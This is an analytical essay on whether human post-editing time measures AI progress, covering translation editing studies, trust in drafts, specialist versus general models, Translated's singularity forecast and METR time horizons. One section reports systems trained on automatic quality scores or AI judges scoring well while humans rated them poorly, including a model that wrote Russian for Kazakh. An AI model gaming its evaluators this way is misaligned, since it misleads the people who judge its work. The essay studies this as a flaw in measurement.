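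Deciding whether something needs correcting takes time even in very short texts. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors on 5,789 English sentences. Each sentence came in three versions, the original and the output of two grammar-correction tools, and a different editor handled each. The tools saved time and led to better final sentences. But editors must decide whether a sentence needs any correction even when a tool has fixed every mistake, and that decision was among the largest influences on editing time, along with paraphrasing and changes to punctuation.

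Edit counts are even less informative for long documents than for sentences. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts bids for public contracts. A person edited one of its bids before submission, and the median answer kept 1.2 percent of its original wording. Judged by edit distance, the draft was almost useless, yet about a fifth of the person's final text matched it, mostly in technical description. The researchers think the draft served as scaffolding, but they didn't time the editing, so the draft could have saved hours or no time at all.

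The need for correction may also depend more on the information a system was given than on its ability. For another bid, the researchers had an AI judge compare the system's answers with those a human team had submitted earlier. The judge listed 70 gaps, and 48 of them concerned facts that appeared nowhere in the system's sources, such as the registration numbers of subcontractors. An editor would have had to add those facts however well the system wrote. If the company gave the system access to more of its files, correction time would fall with no change in the model.

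### Audio descriptions and medical messages

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment outside translation on how draft quality affects correction time. Thirty beginners produced audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen, for five videos of about two minutes each. Each person wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four, two weak and two better. The weak drafts came from a simple instruction to describe the scene, and the better ones from a system that also used professional guidelines, the soundtrack and the earlier scenes.

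| Starting point | Average time | Deletions per video |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 38.4 minutes | – |
| Weak draft | 31.0 minutes | 11.3 |
| Better draft | 13.9 minutes | 1.1 |

The better drafts cut the time by more than half compared with the weak ones (p < 0.001). It is much less certain that a weak draft is better than none. Only the easier videos were described from scratch, and the published p-value for those, 0.032, appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

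Correction time varies with draft quality in a task where the editor has to watch a video, judge what matters and fit the words between lines of dialogue. The amount of change, measured by edit distance, also correlated fairly well with correction time across all the edited drafts, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.53 for the better drafts alone, partly because people changed so little in them.

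The drafts saved time, but the edited descriptions weren't always correct. One of the better drafts, for an origami video, included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. In the draft for a lesson on nerve cells, one sentence gave the wrong position for a drawn circle, and only two of 15 editors revised it.

Both draft descriptions of a cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add baking powder. The instruction appeared in the final descriptions of 14 of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, five of the eight who had the better draft, and one of the six who had the weak one. The groups are small, but the results suggest that correcting a bad draft can use up the attention an editor needs to notice what is missing. The better draft was also faster to correct, but people who used it still left out the instruction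 more often than those who wrote without a draft.

Doctors who edit AI-drafted replies to patients still have to read the patient's message, and often the medical record, because the facts they need are outside the draft. Suppose this reading takes 60 seconds and writing a reply takes 90, for a total of 150. With a draft, the doctor spends the same 60 seconds, then 30 reading the draft and 20 changing it, for a total of 110. Even a perfect draft would only reduce the total to 90 seconds, because the doctor would still have to read the patient's information and the draft.

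A doctor could skim the draft and send it in 30 seconds, but the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues often missed serious errors in AI drafts. The share of time saved also depends on when the software starts timing. A saving of 40 seconds is out of 90 if timing starts when the doctor opens the draft, but out of 150 if it starts with the patient's message.

### Trust and the number of interventions

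How long people check depends on how reliable they think the system is. Lijo describes this with a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects. A draft has some chance of containing an error, and the longer a person looks, the more likely they are to find it. A person who wants to minimise the total cost in minutes, including the cost of errors that get through, should check for this long:

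> checking time = k × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)
>
> threshold = k ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

Here k is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes for k, 600 for a missed error and 10 for a repair, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85 percent. If a smaller share of drafts contain an error, checking isn't worth the time. The person should check each draft for 15.8 minutes if 20 percent contain an error, but for only 4.3 minutes if 2 percent do.

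Suppose the error rate is still 20 percent but the user believes it is 2 percent. The user also checks for 4.3 minutes, so checking time falls by 11.5 minutes, just as it would if the system had become ten times more reliable. But 8.5 percent of the final documents would contain an error, instead of 0.85 percent.

Real people don't calculate like this, and Lijo's own test used AI reviewers, not humans. They checked nine figures in short financial briefs against company filings. When Lijo told them that the briefs had a tenth of their actual errors, they checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. They also tended to check either everything or nothing, while the model predicts a gradual change. The result fits the idea that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, but a trial with human reviewers would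 have to confirm it.

Correction effort for AI agents can also be measured by counting interventions instead of minutes. An intervention is any point at which the user stops the agent, rejects a step or tells it to do something differently. Fewer interventions might mean a better agent, but the count also depends on how people supervise. A new user may review each of an agent's 30 steps and reject three. A month later, the same user may let the agent run and step in once at the end. The count drops from three to one even if the agent makes the same mistakes.

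Experience can also raise the number of interventions. Someone who knows where an agent usually goes wrong may interrupt before it builds more steps on a mistake, while a beginner may let it finish and then discard the result, intervening less but wasting more time. The number depends on step size too, since an agent that does in one step what used to take ten gives its user a tenth as many chances to object.

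To be useful, a count of interventions would need to come with the number of steps the user looked at and an independent check of the finished work. To separate trust from ability, an experimenter could give users the same agent under two names, one with a good reputation and one with a poor one. Any difference in interventions would then come from the users' beliefs about the agent.

### Handing over harder tasks

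As systems improve, people also give them more to do. In an invented example, a developer has ten small tasks and four large ones each month. In year 1 the AI can handle only the small ones, but by year 2 it can attempt them all.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small tasks | 10 × 5 = 50 minutes of correction | 10 × 2 = 20 minutes of correction |
| Four large tasks | 4 × 120 = 480 minutes by hand | 4 × 40 = 160 minutes of correction |
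| Total correction time | 50 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Correction time per AI task | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Total working time | 530 minutes | 180 minutes |

Total correction time has more than tripled, and the average AI task takes over twice as long to correct. But the system is better at the small tasks, is now useful for the large ones, and saves the developer two thirds of the month's work. Anyone who tracked only the average correction time would think the system had become worse.

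This problem affects Translated's series less, since translators correct sentences of ordinary length year after year and the company measures correction time per word. But if clients began to use machine translation for the contracts and novels they once reserved for human translators, the average time per word could still rise while the system improved.

In software, the work people take on has clearly begun to change. Some participants in METR's second experiment said agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew larger as AI use increased, and new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than routine maintenance. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers gave median estimates of a 3x change in their speed but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work. One possible reason is that people spend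 some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. These estimates are self-reported, though, and developers in the first METR experiment were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

The most direct way to deal with the shift is to keep a fixed set of tasks and have comparable people correct each new system's attempts at them. For everyday work, a company could divide correction time by the time each task would have taken by hand. In the example above, if a small task takes 15 minutes by hand, this ratio falls from 33 percent (50 ÷ 150) in year 1 to 29 percent (180 ÷ 630) in year 2, as it should.

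The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of how long the task would take by hand. In the study by Becker and colleagues, developers predicted before each task how long it would take without AI. For the tasks they then did without AI, the correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.59. That is good enough for an average over many tasks but not for judging a single one. The estimates will also become harder to check as fewer people do such work by hand, and they can't be checked against an actual time for tasks that nobody would have attempted without AI.

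## Whether easier correction means greater general capability

Suppose a company has ruled out every confound described so far: comparable translators correct comparable texts with the same care each year, an audit finds no rise in missed errors, and correction time still falls. The system must then have become better at translation. To treat this as progress toward general AI, as Translated does, we also need a reason to think that improvement in translation comes with improvement in general ability.

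### The argument from knowledge of the world

In its 2022 announcement, Translated wrote that many AI researchers consider translation the closest thing to artificial general intelligence, because it needs "accurate modeling of reality" more than any other narrow task does. Translated doesn't name these researchers, but the argument can be judged without knowing who they are.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, includes a sports headline about "a Chippy Exhibition Victory" by a men's hockey team. A translator has to know that chippy play is rough and that an exhibition game doesn't count toward the season. An older translation model from the Chinese company Tencent rendered the headline in Chinese as a narrow win and left out that the game was an exhibition. Its successor wrote that the team had won a fiercely contested exhibition match.

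Translating other sentences takes knowledge of law, chemistry or who is related to whom, and correcting "1.6 billion euros" took some knowledge of investment funds. Because people write about everything they know, a system that translated every text as well as an expert in its subject would need much of what all those experts know. If this is right, the best general-purpose systems should also be among the best translators, and changes that make a system more capable overall should improve its translations.

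Good evidence supports both. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has people score competing systems on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. Most participating teams also used large language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 translation directions that had language models draft several translations, refine them and vote on the best.

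Reasoning also improves translation. *Hy-MT3* compares ten general-purpose models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, and reasoning raised every model's average translation score, by between 1.7 and 11 points out of 100. Size mattered too. Without reasoning, the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models scored 53 and the largest scored 76. AI judges gave these scores, and one of them was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came first when it was allowed to reason. But a separate AI judge also scored all ten models higher with reasoning, so DeepSeek's possible preference for its own output can't explain the whole result.

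Translation skill also seems to improve alongside other skills. Merali found that language models trained with more computation saved translators more time, and in the follow-up experiment, newer models saved more time for consultants, data analysts and managers. The obvious common cause is that the models improved in general.

The scores agree more closely when the systems differ more. When run without reasoning, the ten general-purpose models in *Hy-MT3*, which range from very small to very large, finish in nearly the same order on everyday texts as on texts that require specialist knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Agreement is weaker among more closely matched systems. At WMT 2025, people scored 14 systems on both English-to-Chinese and English-to-Czech translation, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first of the 14 in Czech and eighth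 in Chinese.

The figure is lower partly because strong systems were selected for human scoring. Different annotators also handled each language. Still, the figure suggests that translation scores can distinguish a weak system from a strong one but don't reliably show which of two strong systems is more capable, even at translation.

### A specialist can translate better than a generalist

On July 30, 2026, Translated announced Lara 3, a language model built only for translation. *Introducing Lara 3* (Translated, 2026) reports that professional translators rated it above two leading general-purpose models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody offers Lara 3 for programming or mathematical research. If it translates better than models that can do such work, ranking systems by translation quality doesn't rank them by general capability.

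The test design was sensible. Three translators judged every translation as good or bad for professional use, without knowing which system had produced it, and a translation passed if at least two approved. On passages from WMT 2025, Lara 3 finished slightly ahead of the two general models. The systems also translated 200 English business sentences into 21 languages, and Lara 3 came first in every language. That is unlikely to be luck, although all 21 results depend on the same 200 sentences.

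The lead needs careful interpretation, partly because Translated ran the test itself and chose the judges with its own ranking program. The WMT texts had also been public for months. Translated warns buyers that models may have seen public test sets during training, and tells them to apply the same scrutiny to its own results. In a press release, Translated (2026) credits Lara 3's wider lead on business texts to the way it adapts to a customer's terminology, context and style. That adaptation is valuable to a customer, but the wider lead shows better translation ability only if the other systems received the same glossaries and earlier translations.

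Other specialists have also done well, so the objection doesn't depend on Lara 3. *In the Blind* (2026) reports a comparison of models translating documents that came with images or video. Google's translation model TranslateGemma had the best automatic scores in 11 of 16 language pairs, ahead of GPT-5.5, a Gemini model and several others. Tencent's results show more clearly what a specialist can and can't do. Its larger Hy-MT3 model uses only 3 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

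| Model | Type | Everyday texts | Knowledge-heavy texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | Translation | 91.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | Translation | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | General | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | General | 92.5 | 93.3 |

The smallest specialist almost matches a general model 17 times its size on everyday texts, but is 8 points behind on knowledge-heavy ones. Tencent's team suggests that larger models can store more knowledge about the world. This supports a narrower version of Translated's argument, in which only some texts require broad knowledge. The general model that reasons before answering also beats both specialists on both kinds of text.

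Specialized training can also greatly reduce errors without making the model larger. The bigger Hy-MT3 model has the same number of parameters as its predecessor, but 32 percent of its translations contained at least one mistranslation, down from 56 percent. An editor would have fewer mistranslations to correct, but this result isn't evidence that the model became better at programming or medicine.

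#### What specialists owe to general models

Defenders of Translated's argument could reply that specialized models get much of their skill from general models. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the company Cohere. Its translation model scored 83.6 on the WMT 2026 texts, while the general model it was developed from scored 76.5. That newer general model also beat Cohere's specialized model from the previous year, which scored 70.0. An AI judge gave these scores. On an older test with a different automatic score, the general model was slightly ahead of the new specialized model, by 81.0 to 80.6.

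General progress therefore probably explains part of any long decline in correction time, but the times alone can't show how much. In Cohere's case, the new specialist scored 13.6 points higher than the old one. The newer general model scored 6.5 points higher than the old specialist, and the extra translation training added the other 7.1. An editor who timed corrections for both specialists would measure only the combined effect.

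Translated's series has this problem throughout its later years, because almost all its translators had moved to ModernMT, a system made for translation. The published trend therefore mostly reflects improvements in translation systems rather than in general-purpose AI.

#### Why the average hides missing knowledge

The argument from world knowledge concerns translating every text as well as an expert would, whereas TTE is an average. Suppose one sentence in 50 depends on a fact the system doesn't know, and correcting that sentence takes an extra 3 seconds per word. If the sentences are equally long, the average rises by only 0.06 seconds per word. A company could record 1.06 seconds, close to its target of 1, while the system still lacked the specialist knowledge that made translation seem like a test of general intelligence. Translated's 10-second limit would hide some of the worst cases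 completely.

Even perfect translation wouldn't require every ability that matters. A translator has to understand a legal argument or an engineering plan well enough to express it in another language, but its author has already devised it. The translator also doesn't have to carry out the plan or notice when it stops working.

### Training a system to win approval

Earlier versions of Lara learned mainly by imitating professional translations. A sentence can have several good translations, but this method rewards the model for matching only one. For Lara 3, the company Translated added a final stage of training. The model writes several translations of a sentence and an automatic judge evaluates each one. Training then reinforces the choices marked as good and corrects those marked as errors. This cycle repeats millions of times before any customer uses the model.

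Translated built the judge from its records of how professional reviewers correct translations. The company says the training is meant to make the model produce translations that experts are more likely to approve, which reduces post-editing.

A fall in correction time is better evidence of general progress when it is a side effect of making a model more capable than when developers train for it directly. Similarly, a vocabulary test is a rough guide to a pupil's education because pupils pick up words by reading about many subjects. If a school drills the words on the test, scores rise without the reading, and the test becomes a worse guide to what else the pupils know.

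Direct training can also distort the measure of translation itself. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had trained on rewards from two automatic quality scores, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people also judged. Human judges ranked it lower in most of those pairs. They placed it around tenth for English to Japanese and gave its translations into Egyptian Arabic 3.2 out of 100, although these had topped the automatic ranking. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that automatic scores can easily miss.

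The organizers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores can favour systems that use such scores to choose among their own translations. The training still produced good translations, though not as good as the scores suggested. Human judges ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT best among restricted systems for 10 language pairs.

*In the Blind* reports that one model, asked to translate some film dialogue into Kazakh, wrote fluent Russian. Its output scored higher than every other available translation on three automatic quality metrics. When the researchers chose translations by these scores without checking the language, 162 of 3,277 documents were in the wrong language.

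At Cohere, rewards from an AI judge improved some scores but made the model worse in a few less common languages, because the judge was weak in them. The company had to fix this with another round of training. Lara's judge could have similar gaps wherever the reviewers left few records or missed errors. The model would then learn that some errors go unpenalized, and editors with the same habits as the reviewers might also leave them uncorrected.

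People judged the final version of Lara 3, which is a much better check than automatic scores. But the judges came from the same company's network as the translators whose corrections were used in training, and the two groups probably share some standards and preferences. Testing with independent reviewers who use different house styles would show how much of the advantage remains under other standards, but not whether Lara 3 had gained any ability outside translation.

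### The floor on correction time

Even with perfect reviewers and no special training, correction time stops being informative once drafts become very good. Someone has to read the translation and compare it with the source, however good it is:

> correction time per word = checking time per word + errors fixed per word × seconds per fix

The next table uses the invented figures from the earlier example of a corrector who misses errors, with 1 second to check each word and 20 seconds to make each fix.

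| Errors fixed per thousand words | Seconds per word | Saved by halving the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

Going from 10 errors to 2 would be a major improvement for a hospital or a court, but it saves only 0.16 seconds per word. The gap between the fast and slow quarters of translators at TranslateMedia was much larger, at 4.6 seconds per word.

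Translated says that at the floor of one second per word, checking the machine's work takes as long as checking a colleague's translation that needs no edits. Correction time can't distinguish expert work from better-than-expert work, because a reader has nothing to fix in either. A correct translation takes one second per word to check, even if it is also more elegant than anything the colleague could have written.

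For the WMT 2025 evaluation, a machine translation researcher reread Serbian translations of 40 documents from nine sources and marked both exceptionally natural passages and errors. A system that had ranked in the middle had the highest share of words in exceptional passages, at 5.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the human translation and about 3.5 percent for Gemini. It also made many grammatical errors, which is probably why it ranked no higher. An editor would spend more time because of those errors, but that time would not reflect the quality of the system's best sentences. This was one person's judgment of a small sample, but it shows that quality includes more than the absence of errors.

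The minimum time per word also varies between people. The WMT annotators read translations, marked errors and gave scores, but didn't have to fix anything. They averaged 0.3 seconds per source word for English to Ukrainian and 1.5 for English to Russian. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed didn't predict how well annotators agreed with one another. A company whose average falls to one second per word might therefore have near-perfect drafts, or faster readers and a few remaining errors. The average could even fall below one second if translators stopped opening some segments, as some at Dell did.

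Direct comparison can reveal differences that correction misses, because a person can prefer one of two translations even if neither needs a change. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare systems this way. But comparison becomes harder as the translations become more alike. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, their scores ordered only 55 percent of pairs the same way as the experts' final scores. Human translations may also stop being an independent standard. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations for that year's texts would be machine output that people had corrected or that programs had selected and reviewed.

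### Measures that extend beyond translation

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark, which together predict the system's score:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s determines how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. In an invented example with s = 1, two systems have abilities of 2 and 4. On a benchmark of difficulty 0, they score 88 and 98 percent, so the easy benchmark barely separates them. On one of difficulty 3, they score 27 and 73 percent. When systems approach the top of one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and keep measuring, but a measure based on a translator's reading time can't be extended this way.

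The index comes much closer than TTE to measuring general capability, but it also has weaknesses. Developers can train for benchmarks just as they can for approval, and METR's reviews of AI code showed that code can pass tests without being usable. A single number also suits systems whose abilities rise together, but it would describe a specialist like Lara 3 badly because it can't show both excellent translation and little ability to program. Separate results for each kind of task would show this better, and correction time could be one of those results.

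Formal mathematical proofs can test AI capability beyond expert level without a human editor. Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof of a conjecture that experts have failed to settle. Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, can then test the proof without anyone judging how good it looks.

If a proof-checking program accepted the system's proof, that would show that the system had solved a problem experts had been unable to solve, which no correction time could show. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matched the original conjecture, and success on one problem would be little evidence of ability in other kinds of work. No similar program exists for translation, because no formal rules determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. A translation model could translate the finished proof into flawless Italian,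 which an editor could check at one second per word, and still be unable to work out any step of the proof itself.

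## Forecasting AI progress from falling correction time

Correction time might predict when machine translation will reach a given standard, even if it reveals little about general capability. In 2022, the company Translated projected that if TTE kept falling at the rate it had since 2014, it would reach one second per word "within the next several years". Top professionals would then spend no more time checking a machine's translation than checking a colleague's translation that needed no editing. The company called this "a perfect translation" and the point of singularity.

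"Singularity" normally means a hypothetical moment when AI starts improving itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Translated's version concerns only the time translators spend checking. The company's press release *The speed of progress towards singularity in AI* (2022) narrowed the term to "the singularity in translation" and put it about six years away, around the end of 2028.

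But the company also encouraged the broader interpretation. It linked translation to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its longer article, and said in the press release that many AI researchers call the two equivalent.

Trade and technology outlets mostly limited the forecast to translation. MultiLingual gave the date as 2027 or 2028, and TNW put it about five years after January 2023. Trombetti told TNW that some languages and specialist fields had already reached the point, so any single date can only describe an average.

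The general press went further after Popular Mechanics ran the story under a headline about humanity reaching singularity within seven years. Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (2023) defined singularity as the moment when AI escapes human control. Futurism wrote about AI that upgrades itself, though it doubted that TTE was a good reason to expect a singularity by 2030. The most dramatic version was PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*. Translated had not predicted this, and its own article said machines would never replace humans.

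### Three extrapolations from two numbers

Anyone can rebuild the projection from the reported values, about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 in 2022:

> yearly fall = (3.5 − 2.0) ÷ 7 = 0.214 seconds per word
>
> years from 2022 to one second = (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ 0.214 = 4.7

That puts the date in late 2026, about two years earlier than the press release does. Rounding could explain the difference. If the 2022 value was really 2.2 seconds, which would fit MultiLingual's "just over 2", the line falls by 0.186 seconds a year and reaches one second in mid-2028.

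The straight line can't go on for long, because it would reach zero in 2031 and somebody still has to read the text. A more natural assumption is that the decline slows as it approaches the one-second floor. Suppose the part above one second shrinks by the same percentage every year. It went from 2.5 seconds to 1.0 in seven years:

> yearly factor = (1.0 ÷ 2.5)^(1/7) = 0.8773
>
> time per word = 1 + 2.5 × 0.8773^(years since 2015)

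This curve passes through the same two values but never reaches one second. It reaches 1.1 seconds between 2039 and 2040, because the part above one second takes ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.8773) = 17.6 years to shrink to a tenth of its 2022 size.

Some of the decline may also have come from practice or better software. If these contributed 0.05 seconds a year, about 2 percent of a typical value, the translation systems contributed the other 0.164. At that constant rate, with editors and tools unchanged from 2022, correction time would fall to one second in (2.0 − 1.0) ÷ 0.164 = 6.1 years, in early 2028. With the editors and tools of 2015, correction time would have been 2.35 seconds in 2022 and would reach one second in 2030.

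| Year | Straight line | Exponential decline toward 1 second | Straight line, editors and tools of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| 2026 | 1.14 | 1.59 | 1.34 |
| 2028 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 1.01 |

The figures in the press don't show which curve is right. MultiLingual reports around 3 seconds for 2017, which fits both the straight line (3.07) and the exponential curve (2.92). The company's graph is better evidence and favours the straight line, but the two curves are never more than 0.17 seconds apart between 2015 and 2022. If translators steadily gained experience, that could also have kept the decline straight when it would otherwise have levelled off.

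The forecast date also depends on the choice of unit. In words per hour, correction speed rose from 1,029 to 1,800 over the seven years, or by 110 a year. At that rate, it would reach 3,600 words an hour, or one second per word, in 2038. General capability is hard to put on any scale for a similar reason. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank systems but can't show how far apart they are. Seconds measure time exactly, but cutting correction time from 3 seconds per word to 2 may take a very different amount of progress than cutting it from 2 to 1.

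### Have later figures tested the forecast?

As of December 2026, the date forecast by the straight line has just arrived. A single TTE value for this year would help show which fit is better, since the straight line predicts 1.14 seconds and the exponential curve predicts 1.59. But no value after 2022 appears to be public.

The company has changed the date, though. Translated (2025) announced in February that it expected to reach the "linguistic singularity" by the end of that year, with a more powerful version of Lara. It still defined the singularity by revision time but did not give the current time. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, which mentions GPT-5 and so probably dates from mid-2025 or later, describes a linear decline lasting more than a decade and a singularity that is still approaching, but also gives no figures. Translated's *Lara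 3 Overview* (2026) recommends TTE to buyers as more relevant to real work than automatic scores, but it compares systems using translators' votes of good or bad.

Some indirect evidence comes from about a year before the new deadline, when Translated had three professionals judge each of Lara's translations of 300 business sentences into nine languages. A majority found 65 percent of the translations suitable for professional use, compared with 54 to 58 percent for the rival systems. Presumably most of the other 35 percent needed editing. Only the company's timings could show whether Lara improved enough during 2025.

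### A finish line outside the series

More data wouldn't fix one problem with the forecast. Its endpoint is the time needed to check a translation that requires no edits, but Translated's filters leave only edited sentences in the series, so the data exclude the perfect drafts that would reach that endpoint.

Suppose translators receive 100 sentences of 15 words each. Reading and checking takes 1 second per word, and each sentence that needs an edit takes another 6 seconds. An edited sentence then takes 21 seconds, or 1.4 seconds per word.

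| Sentences needing an edit | Average of all sentences | Average of edited sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | No data |

The system gets almost everything right by the end, yet the average time per word for edited sentences never changes. If that average did fall to 1 second, a translator would spend 15 seconds on a 15-word sentence. The edit would take 6 of those seconds, leaving 9 for checking, or 0.6 seconds per word. Either translators had become faster checkers, in which case one second per word is no longer the right endpoint, or they had stopped checking properly.

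The press release also set a slightly different threshold. It compared correcting a machine's translation with correcting one "completed by their peers", without requiring that the peer's work be free of errors. This matters because professionals often change each other's translations. The Czech post-editors spent 3.17 seconds per word on a finished human translation, and the straight line through Translated's values passes that level in 2016. This doesn't show that machines matched human translators then, because the two sets of times come from different people, texts and software. A valid comparison would need the same editors to correct both kinds of draft under the same conditions.

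### The company's explanation for the straight line

Translated was surprised that the decline was so linear. According to TNW, it had expected progress to slow near the end. Its initial hypothesis was that each further unit of improvement takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that the resources have grown exponentially too. In symbols:

> time per word = a − b × log₂(resources)

Each doubling of resources then saves b seconds. If resources double every d years, correction time falls linearly, by b ÷ d seconds a year.

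The company supports this with three industry figures. Computing power doubles every two years, the number of words translated grows by 6.2 percent a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for training 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If algorithms kept improving at that pace, the combined gain from computing power and algorithms was about 500-fold in seven years (11.3 × 44), or nine doublings. Translated text adds little because it grew by only half over the same period. A fall of 1.5 seconds over nine doublings is about 0.17 seconds per doubling.

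The general idea is plausible because Merali's experiment also found that translators saved time with each tenfold increase in a model's training compute. But the growth rates are for the industry, and the company hasn't shown that its own resources grew as steadily.

The company's recent plans would make a good test of the hypothesis. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) reports that Lara took 1.2 million hours of computing on graphics chips to train, and that the company planned to use 20 million in 2025, which is 17 times as much, or about four doublings. If all of it went into better translation, the hypothesis predicts that TTE would fall by nearly 0.7 seconds in roughly a year, more than three times the usual rate. Such a fall would fit the company's decision to bring the date forward. If TTE kept falling at its old pace, the explanation is flawed.

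The formula also treats all correction time as something resources can reduce. More computing power can remove errors from a draft, but it can't make a person read faster. If the formula applied only to the time above one second, it could still give a straight line down to that floor, but the company would have to explain why resources would keep pace with the difficulty of removing the last few errors. Resources might not keep pace even if the formula correctly explains the past seven years.

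### METR's time horizons

METR also uses human working time to track AI, but it times people doing a task from scratch instead of correcting a machine's attempt. Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how this worked for a set of 228 software tasks. Several engineers, typically about four, attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and a program scored the results. A simple version of the statistical model is:

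> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). In an invented example with α = 6, β = 1 and time in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would complete 73 percent of 32-minute tasks and 27 percent of 128-minute tasks.

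METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented an update based on newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

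METR's measure has two advantages over TTE for forecasting. Its scale has no fixed limit, because METR can add longer tasks once models can complete the existing ones. The human times also stay the same from one model to the next, so people gaining experience or losing patience can't create a trend.

Extrapolation is still risky because a forecast depends heavily on which stretch of the trend it extends. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The post puts the newer pace at tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Over two years, the older rate would make the horizon about 11 times as long, and the newer one would make it 100 times as long.

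METR's own staff have found the trend hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured by then had a time horizon of about five hours, and within weeks a new one reached about 12. Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

#### Confounds in the human times

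A horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. The measured times leave out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

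The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The same is true of correction time, where a constant distortion affects the level but not the trend. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

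Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to add. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. With few tasks near the limit of a model's ability, estimates become very uncertain, and Cotra gives the 95 percent interval for the 12-hour model as 5.3 to 66 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

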